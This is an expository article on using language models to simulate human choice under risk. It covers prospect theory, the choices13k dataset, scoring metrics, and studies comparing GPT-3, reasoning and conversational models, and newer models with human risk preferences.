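# Language models as simulators of human choice under risk

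## Choice under risk, prospect theory and simulated choosers

Research in psychology and economics on choice under risk studies how people choose between options when they know the possible payoffs and the probability of each, as in roulette. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers describe two gambles and record which one each participant picks. Participants often depart from choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff, and they do so in consistent ways.

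In the early 2020s, researchers began to put the same questions to language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. They wanted to know how the models decide and whether a model could stand in for human participants. A choice simulator is a model that outputs the choice, or the choice probabilities, of a person or a population. To judge one, a researcher needs a description of how people choose between gambles, a large record of their choices and a way to score how closely the simulator's output matches them.

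### Expected value and expected utility

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) defines a gamble, or "prospect", as a contract that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, where the probabilities add up to 1. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A coin flip that wins $6 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = +$1, so someone who played it many times would gain about a dollar a flip.

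Expected utility theory replaces each amount of money with its utility, written u, which measures how much the person values ending up with that amount. If the person already owns w, the gamble has the expected utility p₁u(w + x₁) + p₂u(w + x₂) + …, and a rational chooser takes the option with the highest expected utility. A person is risk averse if she prefers a sure amount to any gamble with that amount as its expected value. In expected utility theory, she is risk averse exactly when u is concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the last.

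Whether a choice counts as biased depends on which of the two standards is used. A human bias is a regular departure of human choices from a stated standard. A person who takes $450 for certain over an even chance of $1,000 departs from expected value without breaking any rule of expected utility. However, concave utility does little to explain why people refuse small bets. Suppose a person owns $10,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common textbook assumption. The $6/$4 coin flip is then worth 99.9 cents to her, just under its expected value, so she should take it.

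### Certainty, reflection and framing

Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The choices were hypothetical, and 3,000 pounds was about what a typical family took home in a month. Eighty percent took the sure amount, although the gamble has the higher expected value (3,200). That choice alone is ordinary risk aversion. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the larger prize. If u(0) = 0, the majority's first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), and its second choice implies the reverse, so no utility function is consistent with both.

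The certainty effect is people's tendency to give extra weight to a certain outcome compared with a merely probable one. It also occurs with small sums and real payoffs. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, offered participants a choice between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $45, and let one in ten play for real money. In this group, 78% took the sure $30. In another group, which chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% preferred the $30 prize.

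People who avoid risk when choosing between gains often seek it when the same amounts are losses, a pattern Kahneman and Tversky named the reflection effect. In their study, 92% of respondents chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000, even though the gamble loses more on average.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman told students that a disease would kill 600 people unless the authorities acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. The other group had the same two options, but with the certain one described as 400 deaths, and only 22% took it.

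The 1979 article has a version with money, which is closer to the gambles that researchers now give to language models. One group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a further 500 for certain and an even chance of a further 1,000. Another group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were therefore choosing between ending with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the sure option, and in the second 69% gambled. Evidently people judged each option as a gain or loss from the amount they had first been given, without counting that amount as part of the outcome.

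### The 1992 form of prospect theory

Prospect theory is a descriptive theory, an account of what people do rather than of what they ought to do. It makes two changes to expected utility. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of final wealth, and they weight each outcome by a distorted version of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory the form that most later work uses. Its value function is

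v(x) = x^α for a gain or zero, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss.

The exponents α and β make the function flatten out as amounts grow, so that the step from $10 to $20 counts for more than the step from $110 to $120. The coefficient λ (lambda) measures loss aversion, the weight given to a loss relative to an equal gain; above 1, losses count for more. The probability weighting function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

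When γ (gamma) is 1, this equals p. When γ is below 1, the curve is an inverted S, which raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. Gains and losses each have their own γ (the one for losses is δ in the 1992 article).

The published medians are 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ with gains and 0.69 for γ with losses. These give a 10% chance of a gain a weight of about 0.19, and a 90% chance about 0.71. The value of a gamble with one gain and one loss is the weight of the gain times v(gain) plus the weight of the loss times v(loss). With several gains, the weights are calculated from cumulative probabilities. If a die pays $2, $4 or $6 on its even faces, the $6 gets the weight w(1/6) and the $4 gets w(1/3) − w(1/6), which is the weight for winning at least $4 minus the weight for winning more than $4. Using cumulative probabilities prevents the theory from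 ranking a gamble above another that is better in every respect, which the 1979 version could do unless people first discarded the obviously worse option.

The certainty effect follows from these values and weights. The value of 3,000 is about 78% of the value of 4,000, but an 80% chance has a weight of only 0.61, compared with 1 for certainty, so the sure 3,000 has the higher overall value. When the choice is between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, the weights are 0.26 and 0.29. Their ratio of 0.90 is greater than 0.78, so the chance of 4,000 has the higher overall value.

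In the fourfold pattern, people seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman call this the theory's most distinctive implication. The table gives the median sure amounts that their participants judged equal in value to four gambles on $50, next to the amounts the formula yields with the median parameters.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median sure equivalent | Formula | Attitude |
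|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance to win $50 | $5 | $9 | $7.40 | risk seeking |
| 90% chance to win $50 | $45 | $37 | $34.00 | risk averse |
| 10% chance to lose $50 | −$5 | −$8 | −$6.70 | risk averse |
| 90% chance to lose $50 | −$45 | −$39 | −$37.40 | risk seeking |

The formula gets the direction right in every row but misses the amounts by up to three dollars. It is based on only 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who each received a flat fee of $25 and made choices over three one-hour sessions. Of these students, 22 showed all four attitudes. Individual answers were noisy. When participants valued the same gambles again on another day, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. A simulator's failure to match a particular person may therefore partly reflect noise in that person's answers.

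### The $6/$4 coin flip

Back to the coin flip with the expected value of +$1. The gain has the value 6^0.88 ≈ 4.84, and the loss has the value −2.25 × 4^0.88 ≈ −7.62. An even chance gets a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss. Hence

V ≈ 0.421 × 4.84 − 0.454 × 7.62 ≈ 2.04 − 3.46 ≈ −1.4.

Declining the flip is worth zero, so the theory predicts that a person with these parameters rejects it.

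The predicted rejection is due almost entirely to λ. With λ set to 1 and the other parameters unchanged, the gamble's value rises to about +0.5. The prediction changes from rejection to acceptance when λ drops below roughly 1.3, which makes this gamble a useful test, since a chooser who accepts it is at most mildly loss averse.

The raw data support the same prediction. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what gain would make up for an even chance of a given loss, the median answers were $61 for a $25 loss, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150, or about twice the loss. Six dollars is only one and a half times four. The fitted formula gives a higher ratio than these answers, with a gain of nearly $11 needed to balance a $4 loss. However, none of the losses in the study was as small as $4, so the prediction extrapolates to lower stakes, and researchers still dispute how loss averse people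 are on average.

A value of −1.4 also doesn't determine what share of people would refuse. Predicting that share requires a choice rule, usually one in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(ηV), where η (eta) measures how consistently people pick the option they value more. People would accept the flip about 19% of the time if η is 1 and about 33% of the time if η is 0.5. Anyone who fits prospect theory to choice proportions, human or simulated, therefore has to estimate η along with λ and γ.

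### Description and experience

All the gambles so far have stated payoffs and probabilities. In a choice from experience, the chooser has to learn what each option pays by trying it, as with two slot machines. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, point to two complications: the chooser learns only from noisy samples, and she has to decide repeatedly whether to use the option that has done best so far or explore the other.

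Prospect theory's weighting function takes a stated probability as its input, so it does not apply directly when people learn the odds from outcomes. If a machine pays a jackpot on 5% of plays, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing the jackpot, in which case she can hardly overweight it. A language model could likewise respond to written gambles as people do but fail at learning from outcomes, or the reverse.

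### The choices13k dataset

The classic studies used a few dozen problems, which researchers picked by hand to expose particular effects. So few problems can show that a theory fails, but they are not enough to train a model or to test one on a wide range of choices. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, therefore drew problems at random from a large computer-generated set and gave them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The resulting dataset, choices13k, contains 13,006 problems, each a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each.

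According to its documentation, *choices13k* records the share of each person's five answers that went to gamble B, averaged over everyone who saw the problem. A value of 0.6 could mean that 60% of people always chose B and the rest never did, or that everyone chose B three times out of five. Because both cases produce the same value, a model that matches the recorded proportions may still be wrong about every individual.

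On most problems, participants saw full descriptions of the gambles, but they also saw results after choosing. On one sample screen, gamble B paid 1 with probability 0.6, 44 or 48 with probability 0.1 each, and 50 with probability 0.2. After choosing B, the participant learned that it had paid 50 and that gamble A would have paid 16. From the second choice on, participants therefore had both the description and their experience of earlier results. A language model that reads only the description has less information than they had.

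Participants received $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of one randomly drawn reward, or no bonus if that reward was negative, so they could not lose money. If the $6/$4 flip had come up and been drawn for payment, accepting it would have brought 60 cents or nothing, and a participant who thought only of her bonus would have had no reason to refuse. Any loss aversion in the data therefore appeared despite this incentive.

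Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave no feedback. Most later work uses this subset. They had neural networks learn the value and weighting functions from the data instead of fixing the formulas in advance. The learned curves looked broadly like the classic ones, but unlikely outcomes were overweighted much less than studies of prospect theory usually find, which Peterson and colleagues attributed partly to the wider range of problems. A simulator with a γ closer to 1 than 0.61 might therefore match choices13k well but the 1992 participants poorly.

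### Participant, predictor, trained model

Researchers use language models on such gambles in three quite different ways, and results from one do not transfer automatically to the others.

When a language model is used as a participant, researchers ask it the same question they would ask a person, "What do you choose?" Binz and Schulz took this approach with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, because psychologists have spent decades designing experiments that separate one way of deciding from another. Familiar problems such as the disease problem are poor tests because they and their usual answers appear throughout the psychological literature, and a model trained on them may reproduce the human pattern without having the general tendency. That would be an artifact, a pattern in simulated choices that comes from the model, the prompt or the dataset rather than from the people simulated.

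A model used as a predictor is asked what other people will choose, rather than what it would choose itself. The two questions can have different correct answers. An economist may take the $6/$4 flip herself and still correctly predict that many people would turn it down. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, separated the questions by giving the model three tasks on choices13k: predicting a single person's choice, predicting the proportion of people who would choose each gamble, and making its own choice.

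In the remaining use, researchers fine-tune an existing model on human choices instead of relying on what it picked up from ordinary text. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower dataset. They then test the model on held-out data, which are choices they kept out of the training. The most ambitious example is a model called Centaur. *Centaur* (2024) describes its training set, Psych-101, as 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. If such a model predicts that people refuse the coin flip, the prediction may rest on thousands of records of people facing similar bets. This makes the model more likely to simulate people well, but it can also pick up quirks of the source experiments, such as the bonus that never goes below zero.

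### Measuring the fit

Suppose that on three problems 55%, 60% and 65% of people choose gamble A, and that a simulator gives A probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. The Pearson correlation between the two series is 1, because each 5-point rise in the human percentages goes with a 40-point rise in the simulated ones. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, is also 1. Yet the simulator is badly wrong about how people behave, since it predicts that most people choose B on the first problem and that 90% choose A on the third, where only 65% do.

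Mean squared error detects this. It averages the squared gaps between predicted and observed proportions, so lower is better, and in this example it is 0.092. A model that always answers 60% would score 0.002, even though its predictions don't distinguish between problems. Correlation measures whether predictions are higher for the problems that draw more people towards A.

Liu and colleagues found the same split when they used GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, to predict individual choices. They tested it with and without chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Chain of thought raised the correlation with human choices from 0.58 to 0.63 but also increased the squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The error probably rose because each chain-of-thought prediction was scored as 0 or 1, whereas people rarely agree that completely. The researchers asked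 for these predictions only once, because in a trial on 1,000 problems, repeating a question always gave the same answer. Without chain of thought, the answers varied, so they could ask many times and average them.

The best neural network that Bourgin and colleagues trained directly on choices13k had a squared error of 0.0091, against 0.0402 for a simple linear regression. Zero error is out of reach because chance affects who takes part. When 16 people answer five times each on a problem where the population splits evenly, this adds about 0.003 to 0.016 to the error, depending on how consistently each person gives the same answer.

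Negative log-likelihood scores individual choices. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the choice a person made, averaged over all choices. Again, lower is better. A model that always assigns 50% scores 0.69. If 70% of people choose A, a model that assigns A a probability of 70% scores 0.61. One that assigns it 99% scores 1.39, twice the score of the 50% model, even though it correctly predicts the majority's choice. Negative log-likelihood penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does, and the penalty has no upper limit, so a model that assigns zero probability to a choice someone makes gets an infinite score.

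Accuracy, the share of problems on which the model picks the majority's option, is the easiest measure to interpret but the least sensitive to differences between models. In the analysis by Peterson and colleagues, expected utility with a learned utility function got 81.4% of problems right, prospect theory 82.3%, and a neural network with no built-in psychological theory 84.8%. These are very different accounts of how people choose, yet their accuracies differ by less than four percentage points.

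### Simulated choices as preferences

A preference model scores options by how strongly people prefer them, and developers use the scores to train or steer another system. A choice simulator could supply such scores cheaply for decisions that people haven't been polled about, and Bourgin and colleagues mention aligning artificial agents better with human preferences as one use for good predictive models of choice. But an accurate simulator would also reproduce framing effects and loss aversion, and it is still an open question whether loss aversion is a mistake or part of what people want.

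## Language models as participants: GPT-3 and a comparison of twenty models

### GPT-3 in 2023

When Binz and Schulz published their study of GPT-3 in February 2023, it was still fairly surprising that a general-purpose language model gave sensible answers to such problems. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 on the roughly 13,000 problems of choices13k and scored each by its regret, the expected value of the better gamble minus that of the gamble it chose. Only the largest version did better than random choice, and people did better still. Low regret doesn't make a model human-like, however, because a program that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value has zero regret but none of the biases that prospect theory describes.

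To look for biases, Binz and Schulz used Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems, restated in dollars. The problems come in pairs, and a bias appears as a shift in choices from one problem to the other. For each problem, they recorded the probability p that the largest GPT-3 model picked the riskier option. They then calculated a log-odds ratio for each pair, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) in one problem divided by the odds in the other. They chose the sign so that a positive value means a shift in the same direction as people's.

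In the 2022 preprint by Binz and Schulz, GPT-3's probability of gambling in the money version of the framing problem is 0.515 when the options are gains and 0.617 when they are losses. The odds are 1.06 and 1.61, so the log-odds ratio is 0.41, which counts as a framing effect because it is positive. Among the original participants, 16% and 69% gambled, a log-odds ratio of about 2.5.

By this criterion, GPT-3 showed three of six biases: the framing effect, the certainty effect and the overweighting of small probabilities, in which a step from 1% to 2% matters more than a step from 41% to 42%. It did not show the reflection effect, the isolation effect (a change of preference when a gamble is split into stages) or a greater sensitivity to differences between small amounts than between large ones.

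The table shows how often people and GPT-3 took the riskier option in three of the pairs. The human figures are Kahneman and Tversky's.

| Pair of problems | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty: 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000; then 20% chance of 4,000 or 25% chance of 3,000 | 20%, then 65% | 28%, then 22% |
| Reflection: 80% chance of 4,000 or a sure 3,000, as gains; then as losses | 20%, then 92% | 28%, then 69% |
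| Framing: the same final amounts, as gains; then as losses | 16%, then 69% | 52%, then 62% |

On the best-known certainty problem, GPT-3's choices shifted slightly in the opposite direction from the certainty effect. It counts as having the effect because of other pairs of problems. In one pair, it took the riskier option 20% of the time when the alternative was a sure $2,400, and 39% of the time when both options were chances of about a third.

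GPT-3 also shifted in the same direction as people on the reflection pair in the table, although the article concludes that it lacks the reflection effect. The article describes people as seeking risk with gains and avoiding it with losses, which reverses the standard definition. The preprint's list of contrasts follows the standard definition, so the ratio for the pair in the table is positive if the model gambles more on losses than on gains. The article's conclusion summarizes mixed results, since five contrasts compare a gamble on gains with the same gamble on losses, and GPT-3's ratio is positive in three of them and negative in two.

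One of the negative ratios is very large. GPT-3 chose a 0.1% chance of $5,000 over a sure $5 only 10% of the time, but 83% of the time it chose a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000 over a sure loss of $5. These choices amount to refusing both a lottery ticket and insurance, whereas the fourfold pattern predicts that people buy both.

A weak human benchmark doesn't explain these mismatches. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the 1979 problems with 4,098 participants in 19 countries, and 12 of the 13 contrasts replicated, though the effects were somewhat weaker.

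### Problems the model may have read

Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 twelve well-known puzzles from psychology. It answered six correctly, and its six mistakes were ones that people commonly make. They then altered some of the puzzles. In the original version of one, a witness identifies the taxi in an accident as blue, in a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. GPT-3 did well on this version, but when asked for the probability that the taxi was black, it answered 20%. Another puzzle requires turning over the right two of four cards. GPT-3 solved it at first but got it wrong when the cards were listed in a different order.

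We would expect failures like these from a model that has memorised the usual answers. Binz and Schulz therefore put more trust in experiments with program-generated prompts, since those prompts can't have appeared in the training text. But their test for biases used the famous amounts from 1979, so those problems may also have been in GPT-3's training text. Even so, recall doesn't fully explain the results, because a model repeating the literature probably wouldn't have missed the best-known certainty pair.

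More recent work suggests that a model can learn the general pattern of a bias, not just the published example. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on framing problems. When the prompt did not name the framing effect, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings. When the prompt named the effect, the model chose the sure option 99% of the time under the gain wording and 38% under the loss wording. The gap was even larger on invented scenarios outside medicine (79 points, compared with 62), though it should have been smaller if the model were recalling a textbook figure. The model may have learned the effect and reproduced it when prompted, or it may have detected that it was being tested. The paper used a single pair of prompts for each kind of scenario.

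A model's framing effect can also change direction when the problem is edited. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev answered an original and an edited version of a framing problem. Loss wording raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points in the original version and lowered it by 11 points in the edited one. Its final answers barely changed, and in the edited version it chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses. A study that records probabilities, as Binz and Schulz's did, can therefore find a framing effect where a study that records only answers finds none.

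### Twenty models and 360 people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that the studies that followed the GPT-3 paper gave conflicting accounts. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT models' choices were consistent with maximising some utility function. Ross and colleagues (2024) used utility theory to map the models' biases, and Jia and colleagues (2024) fitted prospect theory to their choices. By 2025, one article had "Prospect theory emerges in large language models" in its title and another was called "Prospect theory fails for LLMs". Some of the conflict is only apparent, since a model can be perfectly consistent and still very risk averse. But the studies also used different models, prompts and gambles, and many had no human participants answering the same questions.

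Ge and colleagues tried to remove these differences by giving the same problems to 20 language models and to 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were commercial and 13 were open, including six partly trained versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers also publish the intermediate stages of training. All the questions came from three pairs of gambles that resemble the classic problems without copying them.

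| Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair appeared once with gains and once with losses of the same size, which makes six questions with stated odds. Ge and colleagues also replaced the odds with lists of past payoffs, either 20 or 100 per option. They drew four lists of each length, adding 48 questions. They asked every question with the options in both orders and with three instructions: give only the answer, add a one-sentence explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every one ten times. Each human participant answered six questions.

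Ge and colleagues calculated how often each model chose a given option in every version of a question. They then correlated each model's shares with those of the other models, the human participants and an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher expected value.

### Two clusters

The commercial models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro are reasoning models, trained for explicit reasoning, mostly in mathematics. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as conversational models, trained mainly for dialogue. Any two models in the same group correlated at more than 0.8, while correlations between models in different groups were typically 0.6 or lower.

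The reasoning models correlated with expected-value maximisation at 0.86 to 1, and the conversational models at less than 0.5. Neither group was much like the human participants, and the reasoning models were less like them than the conversational models were. The highest correlation with the participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku. The difference between the two groups of models remained when the opening words of the prompt changed. Across eight models and three openings, pairs of reasoning models correlated at 0.91 on average, and pairs with one model of each kind at 0.31.

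How much this result shows about people depends on the three pairs of gambles. Human choices correlated with expected-value maximisation at only 0.14, which Ge and colleagues attribute to having picked problems where people tend to depart from it. People's choices agree with it much more on a wider range of problems. In Peterson and colleagues' analysis of the choices13k dataset, expected utility with a learned utility function predicted the majority's choice on 81% of problems. A reasoning model's choices would very likely be closer to people's on that dataset than they are here.

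The expected-value chooser is also completely decisive. It takes the 33% chance of 100 every time, although that option's expected value is only about 1% higher than the alternative's, and a group of people may reasonably split evenly. The human share on each question pools 360 people, whereas a model's share comes from asking one system ten times. As in choices13k, a divided group may consist of people who each always make the same choice. Pooling may therefore partly explain the finding that language models are more decisive than people.

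### Order and framing

A person who understands both options should choose the same one regardless of their order. Reasoning models nearly always did, but the order strongly influenced conversational models' choices. People behaved more like the reasoning models.

This kind of order effect is an artifact, and researchers often hide it by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the results, as Binz and Schulz did. A model that always picks the first option will then appear to choose each gamble 50% of the time, just like an evenly divided population, even though it has no preference between the gambles.

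Ge and colleagues also report that conversational models are more sensitive to gain and loss framing than people are, and that reasoning models are largely insensitive. The result depends on an unusual measure. The study turned gains into actual losses, so choices should reverse, whereas in the disease problem only the wording changes and choices should stay the same. For example, someone who maximises expected value takes an 80% chance of winning 5,000 over a sure 3,500, but takes a sure loss of 3,500 over an 80% chance of losing 5,000. The score therefore compares how often a chooser takes an option as a gain with how often it rejects the same option as a loss, and it counts a complete reversal as perfect consistency.

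A person who shows the reflection effect in full also gets a perfect score, because she takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss. A model that chooses the sure option both times, or gambles both times, scores zero. A group that splits roughly evenly on everything also scores well, which may be why people appeared so consistent. The experiment found that conversational models often fail to reverse their choice when gains become losses. It doesn't follow that they show more of the framing effect than people do, or that reasoning models are free of it.

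*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence on conversational models, from an experiment with the traditional wording. Six models that answer directly chose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes described as lives saved or lives lost. They could first open up to four of seven cards with further information. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit that allowed at least one card, ten still showed an effect of wording, two had a gap between wordings within a 10-point threshold, and six were inconclusive. Two of the models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. The researchers left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had already found them largely insensitive to framing, but the score behind that finding doesn't test for a framing effect of this kind.

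### Outcome histories and explanations

Reading a list of past payoffs is between being told the odds and learning them by trial and error. The chooser has to estimate the odds from a sample but doesn't have to decide what to try next. The sample can also mislead. When the list shows 20 payoffs per option from the first pair of gambles, the option with the lower expected value has the higher total a little under half the time.

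All the commercial models became more like people and less like the expected-value chooser when lists replaced the stated odds. The change was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Ge and colleagues call the difference between the two formats the description-history gap. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw lists, so part of the reasoning models' increased resemblance to people comes from a change in the people.

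Conversational models strayed further from expected value when given lists of 20 payoffs than when given lists of 100. Context limits are an unlikely cause, since even the longer lists took up a tiny part of the text these models can process at once. The open reasoning models were less consistent than the commercial ones. Nearly all of them chose very differently when given samples instead of stated odds, so not all reasoning models treat the two alike. The larger open reasoning models stayed closer to expected value than the smaller ones.

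Asking for an explanation also changed choices, mostly among conversational models. These models usually chose closer to expected value when asked for a one-sentence explanation than when asked for none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often left them further from expected value than asking for a single sentence did. Claude Haiku moved away from expected value with either kind of explanation. More than half of the reasoning models hardly reacted.

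Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without training in mathematics may only become wordier when asked for it. The order of the response could also matter, because the instructions mention the letter A or B before the explanation. A conversational model that follows this order chooses before it explains, so the explanation can't work as a chain of thought. Ge and colleagues didn't test the two orders separately. They also didn't ask people for every kind of explanation, so it is unknown whether explaining would shift people's choices in the same way.

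### What separates the paired models

Commercial models differ in too many ways to show what produces the two clusters. Open models allow a closer comparison because some come in two versions that differ mainly in their later training. Ge and colleagues compared such pairs for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, from Alibaba, and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. In each pair, the version trained for mathematical reasoning fell into the reasoning cluster and the other fell into the conversational cluster.

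The reasoning versions were also much more predictable. When the odds were stated, predictions from a four-parameter form of prospect theory correlated at 0.64 with the choices of the conversational Qwen2.5 model and at 1.00 with those of its mathematical version. The corresponding correlations were 0.57 and 0.99 for Qwen3, and 0.73 and 1.00 for the small Olmo 3 models.

The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 suggest that the difference comes mostly from the example answers used in the first stage of training. Its developers first fine-tuned each model on these answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning. The two later stages had no systematic effect. The small conversational model started as a copy of the small reasoning model after that model's first stage, but was already noticeably less consistent after its own first stage. This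 suggests that further training of a different kind can weaken the tendency to maximise expected value.

Larger models were generally closer than smaller ones both to people and to the expected-value chooser. A model can resemble both at once, and a small model can be erratic in ways that resemble neither.

A model trained for reasoning usually writes out some reasoning before it answers, even if the user sees only a one-letter answer. Its advantage in the comparison may therefore come from what it learned in training or just from the chance to do the calculation first. To separate the two, researchers would have to run the same model with and without the written reasoning.

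### Why the fitted parameters are unreliable

Researchers often summarise a model's choices by fitting prospect theory and comparing the parameters with human ones. The fits by Ge and colleagues show what can go wrong. Their standard version of the theory has a single exponent σ (sigma) for gains and losses, in place of α and β in the 1992 formula. It also has the usual λ and γ, and a parameter for choice consistency, the η from the earlier coin-flip example.

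When both options are losses, the value of each contains λ as a factor, so the difference between the two values does as well. The choice rule multiplies this difference by η, so the predicted choices depend only on the product ηλ. For example, λ = 2 with η = 1 gives the same predictions as λ = 1 with η = 2. These choices therefore can't distinguish people who strongly dislike losses but choose carelessly from people who don't especially mind losses but choose carefully.

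Choices between gains don't involve λ, so they give an estimate of η. Dividing the product λη by that estimate gives λ only if people choose as consistently between losses as between gains. Otherwise, the difference in consistency would be mistaken for loss aversion or would offset it. Gambles that combine a gain with a loss, such as the $6/$4 coin flip, avoid this problem because λ then determines whether the gamble is worth taking. None of the three pairs contains such a gamble.

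For this reason, Ge and colleagues preferred a second version, which drops λ and uses separate consistency parameters for gains and losses. The two versions describe the same human choices very differently.

| Version fitted to the human choices | σ | γ | Other parameters | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate consistency for gains and losses | 0.87 | 0.79 | η = 96 for gains, 0.01 for losses | 0.004 |
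| One consistency parameter, with λ | 0.04 | 0.13 | η = 0.49, λ = 66 | 0.004 |

According to the top row, people have about the same attitude to risk as GPT-5.1 (0.87 and 0.81) but choose between losses almost at random. According to the bottom row, they are extremely risk averse, and their loss aversion is almost thirty times the classic estimate of 2.25. Both rows have the same squared error, so the error gives no reason to prefer either one.

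The γ of 0.13 isn't a plausible description of how people treat probabilities. With that value, the weighting function gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.011, a 33% chance 0.009 and an 80% chance 0.011, but nobody weights a 10% chance more heavily than a 33% chance.

Estimates for the models are no more reliable. GPT-5.1 has a σ of 0.87 and a γ of 0.81 in the preferred version, but 1.33 and 1.16 in the standard version, which would make it risk seeking with gains and inclined to underweight small probabilities. The estimates can differ this much because both sets of parameters rank the gambles in all three pairs the same way, as does expected value. A model that always takes the higher expected value is compatible with both sets, and the fitting program ends up somewhere in that range more or less by chance. The 95% interval that Ge and colleagues calculated for GPT-5.1's σ, 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't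 contain their estimate of 0.87.

For people, the interval for σ runs from 0.32 to 3.59. The interval for γ runs from 0.01 to 2.21, which includes strong distortion of probabilities in either direction. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise estimates. The split between the two clusters doesn't depend on these estimates, since it also appears in the raw choices.

### Models released after GPT-5.1

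*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models across five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. Each model chose between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens had no value outside the game. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which a chooser switches from the gamble to the sure option. A risk-neutral model has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 in this game, because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens and the model switches between 9 and 10.

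GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning modes, although in some conditions the prompt asked for reasoning. Newer models therefore seem to come close to expected value even without a separate reasoning step, and the distinction Ge and colleagues drew between conversational and reasoning models may be weakening.

The newer models also gave more consistent answers, and Mikaelson and colleagues think both changes have the same cause. A model that calculates expected value gets the same result however the question is worded. Earlier models were closer to risk neutral in the conditions that make this calculation easier, such as when they saw all the sure amounts together or could reason in writing before answering. If this is right, order did not affect the reasoning models in the study by Ge and colleagues because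 they calculated expected value, not because of a separate trait.

The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 stayed almost constant when the researchers changed the order, wording or answer format, while those of Claude Opus 5 moved by up to 1.5 tokens. The article's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable. Opus 5 was also strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In a scenario about a teachers' pension fund, it calculated that the riskier investment had the higher expected return but rejected it because a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them.

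Even the steady models don't always maximise expected value. When the payoffs were dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral with an average payoff of $10, but gave up about 8% of expected value to avoid risk when the average was $10 million. For example, it would accept roughly $9.2 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lower stakes and about 15% at the higher. People also become more risk averse at high stakes, so the models may have learned this from human text, but Mikaelson and colleagues think it just as possible that later safety training made them cautious.

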